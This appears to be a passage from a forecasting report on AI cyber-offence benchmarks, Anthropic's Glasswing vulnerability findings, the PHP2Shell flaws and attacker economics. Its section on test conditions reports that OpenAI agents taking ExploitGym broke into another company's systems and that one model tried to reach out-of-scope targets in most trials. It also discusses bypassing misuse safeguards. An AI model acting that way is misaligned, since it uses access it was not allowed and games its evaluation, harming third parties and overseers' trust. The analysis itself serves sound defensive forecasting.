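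There is less evidence on defenders who respond during an attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes simulations in which an automated defender changed the network's settings while AI agents attacked it. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics sells defensive AI, and few companies yet have a defender that reacts this fast, so the result is better evidence of what defence could achieve than of what attackers face today.

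Most headline scores come from models without their safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with attacks. Testers remove them to measure what the model can do. Safeguards can reduce a score to zero, as when GPT-5.5 wrote no exploits in ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters on. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before its first action. A score without safeguards therefore applies to approved users, anyone who steals the model, and anyone who gets around the safeguards.

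Safeguards against misuse have become harder to get around, but it is still possible. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on cyber requests written to trick it, the model refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model, although OpenAI runs further filters behind it.

Attackers can also wait for open models, which anyone can download and run without outside control. The AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks and that their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

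Test conditions, such as the time limit, also affect scores. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks in May 2026, or 13.4%, but Machine Heart reported 25.95% for the same model a month later, which would be 233 tasks. A longer time limit, different instructions or a looser definition of success could each explain the difference. In the May test, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret value in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the intended one. Wang and colleagues did not count those 90, though they would be just as useful to an attacker.

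The price per attempt can be misleading too. GPT-5.5's attempts in ExploitGym cost an average of $34.55, and its successful ones only $22.99. But a buyer of exploits has to pay for the failures as well:

cost per working exploit = $34.55 × 898 attempts ÷ 120 successes = about $259.

Every type of limit favours some models over others. ExploitBench limits the number of turns because a cost limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise models with slow service.

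A benchmark that scores models on finding flaws should also count false reports. Suppose two tools each find eight of the ten flaws in a program, but one also makes two false reports and the other makes 400. Both score 80%. If each report takes half a day to check, checking takes five days for the first tool and 204 for the second. Tests that require a proof of concept avoid most of this problem, because a machine can check whether the proof of concept works. But a model that scores high on such a test may still produce many false reports when asked for a written list of suspected flaws.

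Finally, the answers may have been in the model's training data. ExploitBench uses public flaws reported since 2024, and OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score might reflect prior exposure to them. So it assembled a second set of 20 severe flaws in the same browser engine, dating from June to August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on these, according to noze.

Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder. The test included only 20 of them, so the model's true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A forecaster estimating how the model would do on next month's flaws should still start from the 39%. The model also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during this test, which it could not have memorised.

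Some models cheat by looking for the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then built a version with the hardest tasks and tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Cheating this way makes a model's score overstate its skill at the assigned task, but it is also a worrying skill in itself.

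### The December 2026 result

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run. The institute tested each model 12 times, and an unrelated technical fault ended one of GPT-6 Astra's runs early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt.

| Question | Answer for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
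| Did the testers know or plant the flaws? | They planted no route, so the models had to find one |
| How realistic was the target? | A purpose-built company network with many standard protections, but no cloud systems or real users |
| Were defenders active? | Automated controls only, with nobody watching or responding |
| Were the safeguards on? | No |
| How many attempts and how much money? | 12 runs per Astra model, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
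| How many false reports were there? | The question doesn't apply, because only a takeover counts |
| Could the answers have been in the training data? | Very unlikely, because the network was new and had no internet access |

The result on the last question is unusually strong. The institute spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The models had to work out their own route. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A forecaster can no longer assume that AI will fail at long attacks on an unfamiliar and reasonably well-protected network.

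GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins in a row are also unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher. But all the runs were on the same network, so they show that the model can repeat its success there and give much less information about how many other companies' networks it could take over.

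Some reports chose the most dramatic figures, which came from the fastest run. It took five hours and 18 minutes and cost $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also disputes the claim that the model did in five hours what took humans five months. The humans spent those months building the network, and nobody has published how long human attackers would need to take it over.

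The median cost of $168 covers only the use of the model, but it is low enough that computing costs would not stop many criminals. One attempt on each of 1,000 networks would cost $168,000. A ransom gang would also have to get into each network, stay unnoticed, find something worth holding to ransom and negotiate with the victim, none of which the test measured.

The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. The result therefore provides little evidence of how often they could break in from the internet. In the next version, the institute plans to test models starting from outside and from inside separately. If they succeed from outside as well, forecasters should raise their estimates of how many intrusions AI could carry out from start to finish.

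The models also did not have to hide, and Irregular's tests suggest that this could matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its short evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra took over Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. Skill at getting through a network seems to have improved much faster than skill at staying unseen. A company with a good security team may therefore be better protected than the Zero Energy result implies. A small firm where nobody reads the alerts gets little benefit, because an attacker there doesn't have to hide either.

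Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models could not look anything up on the internet, and the network was smaller than most, with fewer ways in. The institute calls the results "a floor".

The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was tested is more permissive than the one ordinary users have, and OpenAI gives it only to approved security users. But if open models stay four to seven months behind, some should reach GPT-6 Astra's level in the first half of 2027. A forecast for late 2027 should therefore put less weight on safeguards than one for the next three months.

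### Why a score is not a probability of harm

Shaikh grouped the 603 flaws by EPSS score and by CVSS score, and FORGE triggered about 68% of them in every group. It triggered flaws that attackers would probably use about as often as flaws they would probably ignore. At $1.50 each, trying all 48,196 CVEs published in 2025 would cost about $72,000, if FORGE could handle every kind of flaw. VulnCheck's list for that year has 884 newly exploited flaws. Being able to trigger a flaw cheaply in a prepared application is evidently a small part of why attackers use it.

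An invented example shows how a score can double with little effect on attacks. Each month, 50 new flaws attract criminals. Ransom gangs want 40 of them but have the staff to use only 12 in campaigns. Cryptocurrency-mining gangs want the other 10 and can use every exploit they get, because their attacks are fully automatic. Both groups rely on an AI system whose success rate on real flaws equals its benchmark score.

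| | Score of 40% | Score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for ransom gangs | 16 | 32 |
| Flaws the ransom gangs use | 12 | 12 |
| Working exploits for mining gangs | 4 | 8 |
| Flaws the mining gangs use | 4 | 8 |
| Total flaws exploited | 16 | 20 |

The score doubles, but the number of exploited flaws rises by only 25%. The ransom gangs are limited by staff, so better exploit writing only gives them a wider choice of flaws. They might choose more damaging ones, so harm could rise even though the number they exploit stays at 12. If human experts already write exploits for the flaws the gangs want most, the increase would be even smaller, because some of the AI's successes would duplicate the experts' work.

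The opposite can happen when an attack needs several successes in a row. Suppose attackers want to get into 50 well-protected products, each of which requires three working exploits, and the AI gets one try at each exploit. With a success rate of 40% per exploit, the chance of all three working is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so attackers get into about three of the products. Doubling the score to 80% raises that chance eightfold, to 51.2%, and attackers get into about 26.

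This result depends on the AI having only one try at each exploit. If it can make five independent tries at each, a success rate of 40% per try gives it a 92% chance of completing any one exploit and a 78% chance of completing all three. Doubling the rate per try to 80% then raises the chance of a complete attack only from 78% to nearly 100%. Attackers who practise on their own copy of a product can usually try again. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so a more reliable model helps an attacker more there.

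So far, scores have risen much faster than known exploitation. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that pace. Doubling every 4.7 months, capabilities would grow almost sixfold in a year. CISA's additions to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 45% in 2026. The two figures have different units, and attackers had little access to the best models, so the gap does not prove that something other than AI capability limits attacks. Still, it shows that forecasters should not assume attacks will grow as fast as scores.

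A new score is better used to update one stage of a forecast at a time. A higher ExploitGym score with the defences on would justify raising the estimated share of flaws for which attackers can obtain an exploit. It would justify raising the estimate of flaws exploited only if attackers also have the staff, reachable targets and motive to use the extra exploits. The Zero Energy result concerns a later stage, what intruders can do once inside, and could raise the expected number of victims per exploited flaw without changing the number of flaws.

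## Tracing AI-found flaws to publication, repair and attack

Outsiders can trace some AI-found flaws in real software from the first report to a fix and, occasionally, to an attack. In July 2026, Garrity traced Anthropic's Project Glasswing from 23,019 claimed findings to 126 published CVEs and one exploited flaw. Only 1,611 of the findings had entries in Anthropic's public ledger. The drop from 23,019 to one reflects far more than attackers' choices, so a forecaster cannot treat the ratio as an exploitation rate.

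### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). The project gives partners in industry and open source access to Anthropic's Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to the people who maintain open-source code. Outsiders can measure only this open-source work, because Anthropic's public figures don't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

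Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in the ledger. An entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed. The entry proves that Anthropic had the details on a certain date, but not that the flaw is real.

By July the ledger had not changed since its launch in May, so Garrity was comparing two-month-old findings with up-to-date CVEs. Anthropic (2026) gives totals as of 2 November. The table lists them beside the May totals, some of which come from The Hacker News (2026).

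| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Confirmed valid by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 times |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 | 8.3 times |

Totals at the later stages grew much faster than at the first. The share of reported findings with a patch rose from 6% in May to 12% by November. The low totals in early summer were therefore partly due to how little time had passed, the same censoring that affects recent groups of CVEs.

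### Why most findings have not become CVEs

No human has checked most of the candidates. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those. If the same share of all candidates were valid, there would be about 36,000 real flaws. But the reviewed findings may not be typical, and maintainers can apply a stricter test than reviewers do.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos produced five findings in curl. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

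Anthropic now skips the outside review for some projects, and its OSS Scanner sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who have opted in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, so at most 44% were valid. If that share applied to every candidate, only about 17,000 would be real. Many researchers had already searched curl, so the valid share is probably higher in other projects, but the true total could still be well below 36,000.

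Even confirmed flaws may wait to be reported. By 2 November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after a review. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, and warns that these may include false positives. If the two routes do not overlap, about 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company contacts maintainers according to the severity of the findings and how many reports each maintainer already has. This limits maintainers' workload but leaves flaws open for longer, and other people may find them in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

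Duplicates reduce the total further. The ledger marked two findings as duplicates in early September and 1,654 in November. VulnCheck gives the November figure as 4.4% of all findings, but this probably understates the problem, because Anthropic seems to give a status only to findings it has listed in the ledger. In September, the fixed, withdrawn, duplicate and pending findings added up exactly to the number of ledger entries. Duplicates make up 23% of the 7,349 findings that VulnCheck counted as public in November. They mean that there are fewer flaws than findings, but the share of valid findings could still be high, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw. Anthropic had also withdrawn 419 findings.

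VulnCheck and Anthropic report very different numbers of repairs. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Over the same period, the count of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Much of the difference may come from timing, because a patch can enter the dashboard's total as soon as it lands, but Anthropic keeps the finding's details secret until the disclosure window closes. Garrity also suspects poor record-keeping, because Anthropic's separate lists of CVEs and advisories did not match the main ledger in September.

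The dashboard is the better guide to repairs, and it still shows slow progress. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and patched 629. At about 104 patches a month, they would need more than three and a half years to patch the remaining 4,458, although some will turn out to need no patch. With this backlog, the rate of fixes would barely change for a long time even if discovery stopped now.

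A patch does not always produce a CVE. The 733 advisories include both CVE numbers and GitHub's own security advisories, and one flaw can have both. Some identifiers also stay unpublished until the disclosure window closes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. If this replaces the current 90 days, the delay would shrink, and the number of published CVEs could jump early that year without any increase in discovery.

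Many fixes will never get a CVE number. The 18,000 issues in EconoTimes' headline were in Anthropic's internal systems, where no outside customer has to install an update. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across all of Glasswing, over three times the number of candidates on the dashboard, so most must be outside the open-source work that outsiders can follow. When a partner fixes one of these flaws without disclosing it, attackers lose an opportunity but no public count increases.

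VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them. That is about one in every 19,000 of the 37,966 findings, but it is a poor guide to how many attackers could eventually exploit, because most of the findings had not yet been made public. If all 6,009 confirmed flaws eventually become CVEs and attackers exploit 1% of them within a year, which is the central estimate for CVEs in general, that would be about 60 exploited flaws.

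### A quicker result at Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much easier task than the hundreds of open-source projects on Anthropic's list. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, or about five times the 2025 pace.

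Mozilla assigned the severity ratings, which makes them more reliable than a model's own. Among the findings in Glasswing's September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mozilla's share was 14 out of 22, or 64%, but with so few flaws the underlying share could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%, so the Firefox flaws were not necessarily more serious than those in the ledger.

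The main difference was the attention each finding received. Mozilla worked directly with the researchers on one product. Glasswing's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, some with very few people to read them. At PHP, which most websites depend on, the security team published 15 CVEs between July and mid-October 2026 and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A forecast of published AI-found flaws should therefore depend heavily on who receives the reports, and forecasters should not apply a browser maker's rate to small projects.

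### How many AI-found flaws go uncredited

Any study of AI-found flaws has to start from public credit, which is patchy. When VulnCheck searched CVE records in April, it found 75 that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and another ten came from work with outside partners. Only one named Glasswing. The count therefore depends on the search term, and the 75 include some flaws that Anthropic did not discover.

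The ledger does not solve this problem. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE in Anthropic's original announcement of the project.

Garrity combined his own list with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and found 1,061 CVEs credited to AI-assisted discovery. About 35,400 CVEs came out in the first half of 2026, some 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Even if all 1,061 came out in the first half of 2026, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase. Either AI finds many more flaws than it is credited with, or most of the increase has other causes.

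Microsoft attributed its record July update to AI, which supports the first possibility, but other causes may also matter, including the growing number of organisations that assign CVE numbers. The 1,061 AI-found flaws are a sample, so a forecaster should not use that number as the total. The sample is probably not random, because those who find a serious flaw in famous software have more reason to advertise how they found it.

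### Whether attackers favour AI-found flaws

Attackers had used 14 of Garrity's 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, and he concluded that this closely matched the rate for all vulnerabilities. Securin, which sells vulnerability intelligence, found a higher rate among AI-found flaws. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026) found 4 of 185 AI-found flaws (2.2%) on Securin's own list of known exploited flaws, compared with 208 of all 40,323 CVEs from 2026 (0.5%).

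Both samples contain few exploited flaws, so chance could have greatly affected the results. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each count.

| Group of flaws | Exploited | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-found, Garrity | 14 of 1,061 | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
| AI-found, Verma | 4 of 185 | 2.2% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
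| All 2026 CVEs, Verma | 208 of 40,323 | 0.52% | 0.45% to 0.59% |
| Credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck in November | 2 of 442 | 0.45% | 0.05% to 1.6% |

Verma's AI-found flaws were 4.2 times as likely as the average CVE to be on the list. If their true rate were the ordinary 0.52%, a sample of 185 would include four or more listed flaws about one time in 60. This is fairly good evidence of a difference, but it depends heavily on a single case. With three listed flaws instead of four, the chance would be about one in 14. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, since the interval runs from barely above the ordinary rate to about ten times it.

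Garrity's comparison has a different problem. He compares a cohort rate of 1.3% with a period ratio of 1.4%, but old flaws first exploited in 2026 push up the period ratio.

A fairer baseline is the share of CVEs published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited by the end of June. VulnCheck recorded about 200 that were exploited within 31 days of publication, or 0.6%. The timing of exploitation in 2025 suggests that about 40 more would have been exploited before July, for a total of about 0.7%. The next table compares the 14 known cases with the number each baseline would predict for 1,061 flaws.

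| Baseline for all CVEs | Rate | Expected among 1,061 | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period ratio, as Garrity used it | 1.4% | 15 | 0.9 |
| Cohort rate after a full year (estimate) | 1.0% | 10 | 1.4 |
| Cohort rate by the end of June (estimate) | 0.7% | 7 | 1.9 |
| Cohort rate after 31 days | 0.6% | 6 | 2.3 |

Against the end-of-June baseline, attackers exploited AI-found flaws about twice as often as others, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 60 tries. This comparison assumes that the 1,061 flaws were published at the same times as other CVEs from early 2026. If some were published in 2025, they had longer to attract attacks. If every flaw had been public for a full year, the 14 cases would be only 1.4 times the expected number, and chance would produce at least that many about once in seven tries. If most were published in May and June, the true gap would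 be wider than the table shows.

Once the baseline is comparable, Garrity's data therefore show excess exploitation, as Verma's do. But the two results are not independent, because the same well-known flaws probably appear in both samples. The 442 flaws credited to Anthropic show no such excess. At the ordinary cohort rate, attackers would have exploited two or three of them, and VulnCheck found that they had exploited two.

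Missing credit could also make AI-found flaws look riskier than they are. Suppose AI found 10,000 of the flaws published in early 2026, but only the 1,061 most prominent were publicly credited to it. Attackers used 14 of those, and they used the other 8,939 at a rate of 0.6%, or about 54. The true rate for AI-found flaws would then be 68 out of 10,000, or 0.7%, the same as for everything else. Prominence, rather than discovery by AI, would explain why attackers used the credited flaws more often.

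Verma presents public exploit code as another sign of danger. Public exploits existed for 29 of the 185 AI-found flaws (15.7%) and for 4.1% of all 2026 CVEs. Verma calls this a fivefold difference, but these figures give a ratio of 3.8, which is still too large to be chance. For one flaw in the web server nginx, 37 separate public exploits appeared in little over a week. But many recent public exploits do not work, and researchers who write about AI discovery have an incentive to publish a demonstration. The exploit figures are therefore weaker evidence about attackers than the smaller number of confirmed attacks.

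For now, a forecaster could assign flaws publicly credited to AI 1.5 to 2 times the ordinary cohort rate. The ordinary rate is a better starting point for the much larger number of flaws that AI probably found without credit.

### What kinds of flaws AI finds

The type of flaw could explain much of the higher rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that 50% of the flaws probably discovered by AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on the target from another machine, as with the photo upload in Lantern, the invented web server, and attackers value it highly. If they used only such flaws, and used them equally often whoever had found them, the exploitation rate would be 50 ÷ 26, or 1.9, times as high for AI-found flaws. That happens to match the difference in Garrity's data.

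AI might be especially good at finding flaws that allow remote code execution, or researchers might aim it at software where those flaws are common. The choice of software alone could explain why AI finds many of them. As a made-up example, suppose that 60% of flaws in browsers, operating systems and servers allow remote code execution, compared with 20% of flaws in other software.

| | AI-found flaws | Other flaws |
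|---|---|---|
| Share in browsers, operating systems and servers | 75% | 15% |
| Share in everything else | 25% | 85% |
| Share that allow remote code execution | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% | 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26% |

The example reproduces Google's figures exactly, although the AI has no special talent for finding dangerous flaws. It only searches in different places.

Some evidence suggests that researchers do aim AI this way. Verma found that memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of its memory, accounted for 57.7% of the weakness labels on AI-found flaws and 19.0% of those on all 2026 CVEs. (The same article elsewhere gives 50.1% and 18.4%.) Injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command, accounted for 3.8% of the labels on AI-found flaws and 20.1% of those on all 2026 CVEs. Browsers and operating systems are mostly written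 in languages that permit memory corruption, while injection is common in websites and their plugins. The best-known AI projects also concentrated on major software such as Firefox.

The mix of flaw types probably does not explain Google's whole gap, though. That would require about 76% of memory-corruption flaws, but only 14% of all others, to allow remote code execution. With Verma's second set of figures, the required shares are 88% and 12%. These shares look implausible because many memory errors only crash a program or can be exploited only with prior access to the machine, while many injection flaws let an attacker run commands.

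A proper test would compare flaws within one product. If AI and human researchers searched the same version of Firefox and the AI still found a larger share of flaws that allow remote code execution, the choice of target could not explain the difference. If the choice of target did cause the gap, the gap should also shrink as AI searches spread to ordinary software. Until someone separates the effect of target choice from that of AI discovery, a forecast should start with the product and type of flaw and add little or nothing for AI discovery, to avoid counting the same danger twice.

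### BeyondTrust and PHP2Shell

Garrity lists BeyondTrust among the software makers whose products had AI-found flaws that attackers exploited. Six groups were attacking the flaw in its remote access software, CVE-2026-1731, within a week of its disclosure in 2026. The speed of these attacks suggests that the exploit was easy to build or copy. The software was also an attractive target, because controlling it can give attackers access to many other machines.

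PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, looked far more dangerous. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In the first flaw, a request that hit PHP's memory limit while data was being prepared could leave the data half-finished, and PHP later treated it as valid. On a common type of server with default settings, a stranger could use this to run code. In the second, an error could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

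The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer saw signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI separately reported the same underlying mistake, and Calif's report showed that an attacker could use it to run code. The label "AI-found" does not convey that the problem was already known and that AI-assisted research turned it into an emergency.

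The developers worked on a fix in secret and planned to release it on 21 October, but details began to leak the day before. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that, according to the foundation, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit and the security company Chainguard released files containing the fix early. At least one attacker may have known about the flaw earlier. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's report of an attempted attack on one of its decoy systems on 17 October. It is unclear whether that attacker had obtained leaked details or found the flaw independently.

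Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. The operators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, soon joined the attacks. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that there was still no confirmed break-in as of 23 October.

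Confirmed successful attacks came within days, but they were few. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes one recorded by a decoy system and at least six seen by the security firm GreyNoise. The security company Dream reported the largest known case, which it attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24 (the title of Dream's report gives 25 servers). They had written a version of the exploit for that type of firewall and needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control.

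These details help explain why the feared wave of attacks did not arrive in the first weeks. An exploit for a memory error has to put the right data in the right place. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai links to, says the attacker's requests must reach the same slot on the server. This works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Wiz, another security company, had found no public exploit that worked from start to finish against any target, although some of its partners had private ones that worked against several.

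Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also credits the coordinated release. The largest web hosts received the fix before the public, and Whittaker reports that the secrecy largely held despite the leak. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins and concluded that the internet had been lucky. The argument continued in December, when Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

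The evidence partly supports both descriptions. The flaws were real, and skilled attackers used them against targets including servers linked to the US government. But early forecasts gave too much weight to the number of websites running PHP and the existence of an exploit, and too little to the work of making the exploit reliable on each type of server. BeyondTrust has far fewer installations than PHP, yet several groups began using its flaw within a week. For a new flaw, the number of independent groups with a working exploit after a few days may be a better early sign of widespread attacks than the number of exploitation attempts.

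PHP2Shell could still do more damage. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 on versions that no longer receive updates. Not all are vulnerable, but Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Dream's case, the attackers left only a backdoor, so any harm to those owners may come months after the attack.

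## Judging how attackers respond when flaws become cheaper to find

Attackers leave most known flaws unexploited, and a forecaster needs to know why. If the reason is that exploits cost too much to build, AI that writes them cheaply will bring more attacks, but it will make much less difference if attackers already have all the access they can use. A simple economic model helps to work out which attackers would change their behaviour, and how cheap exploits would have to be before they did.

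### Why one exploit is often enough

Suppose a gang breaks into servers running Lantern, the invented web server, and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. It already has an exploit for the photo-upload flaw. A researcher then publishes a second flaw, in the password-reset page. Most owners who haven't fixed the first flaw haven't fixed the second either, so the gang can already get into most of the servers that a second exploit would open.

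Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, put this into a formula. The value of an exploit is the number of machines it reaches, times the revenue from each, minus the cost of the exploit. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, add the effects of patching and delay. In their version, the attacker postpones a new exploit when

C ÷ (r × N) > δ ÷ (λ + δ) × (θ_new − θ_old).

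C is the cost of the new exploit, N is the number of machines and r is the revenue per machine. The attacker's existing exploits reach a share θ_old of the machines, and adding the new one raises this share to θ_new. Owners patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The condition is easiest to interpret if r is what a machine would be worth to the attacker without any patching. Then δ ÷ (λ + δ) is the share of that value that remains once patching is taken into account.

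Suppose the gang earns $120 a year from each of 10,000 Lantern servers. With δ at 0.2 a year, a server that nobody ever patched would be worth 120 ÷ 0.2 = $600. With λ at 0.8 a year, about 55% of owners install the fix within a year, and a server is worth only 0.2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%, of that amount. Each added server is therefore worth $120.

The photo-upload exploit reaches 60% of the servers. Adding an exploit for the second flaw raises this to 61%, a gain of 100 servers worth $12,000 in total. If an expert would charge $20,000 for the second exploit, the left side of the condition is 0.0033, which is more than the 0.002 on the right, so the gang waits. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the left side falls to 0.0003 and the gang builds the exploit.

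### When cheap exploits change the answer

The same gang might have six unused flaws to choose from in Lantern and other programs. Taken in order of value, they would add 1,000, 300, 100, 20, 5 and 0 servers that the gang's other exploits do not reach. The last cost in the table is the average for a working exploit from GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym benchmark.

| Cost of each exploit | Exploits worth building | Servers added |
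|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 1,300 |
| $5,000 | 3 | 1,400 |
| $259 | 5 | 1,425 |

From the first row to the last, the number of exploited flaws rises fivefold, but the number of added servers rises by only 43%. A catalogue of exploited flaws would show the fivefold rise, even though the gang had gained few extra victims.

This happens because the gang could already afford to exploit the best flaw. If nobody had the skill to exploit it without AI, cheap AI would add the first 1,000 servers as well, and the number of victims would jump. Recorded Future judges that AI tools are most effective when capable operators use them. As long as that holds, AI mostly lowers costs for people who could already write exploits, and the extra flaws they exploit should be the less valuable ones.

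A gang also has to pay for testing each exploit, fitting it into its other tools and disguising it from security software. Allodi and colleagues treat this upkeep as negligible and say that the model would need revising if it became expensive. If upkeep cost $1,000 for each flaw, the fifth exploit in the example would no longer be profitable, even with AI writing the code for $259. The attacker in the model becomes the traditional "all-powerful" attacker, who may use any flaw, only if these other costs fall as the cost of writing a new exploit approaches zero.

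The model also assumes that every extra machine brings in the same revenue. That is reasonable for automated mining, but not for a ransom gang that is short of staff. Cheaper exploit writing is therefore most likely to overturn the old pattern among attackers who can automate everything after the break-in.

### How well the model fits past attacks

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the antivirus company Symantec covering more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. The model predicts that attackers will mostly reuse the old flaw, sometimes switch to a flaw in a different version of the software, and almost never use a second flaw in the same version.

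The data broadly fit these predictions, though the results for server software were mixed. Attackers were also slow to change exploits. A second attack was not as likely to use a new flaw as the old one until around 800 days after the first.

Internet Explorer 7 was an exception. Attackers exploited two flaws in that version, which had become public 98 days apart. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other, rearranged and with different variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to write, and attackers used it even though it gave them access to few additional machines. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is the closest case in the data to AI writing exploits with almost no effort from attackers.

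The 2015 study used old Symantec attack data, from July 2009 to July 2012. The data also leave out most spies and other attackers who pick their victims individually. The model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern, but they doubt this explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets.

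Attackers may ignore most flaws because exploits take too much work to develop or because too few people have the skill. The distinction matters less for forecasting, because AI would relax both limits. Neither explanation supports a forecast that attackers will keep ignoring most flaws once exploits become easy to develop. That forecast needs a separate argument that attackers have run out of staff, targets or ways to make money.

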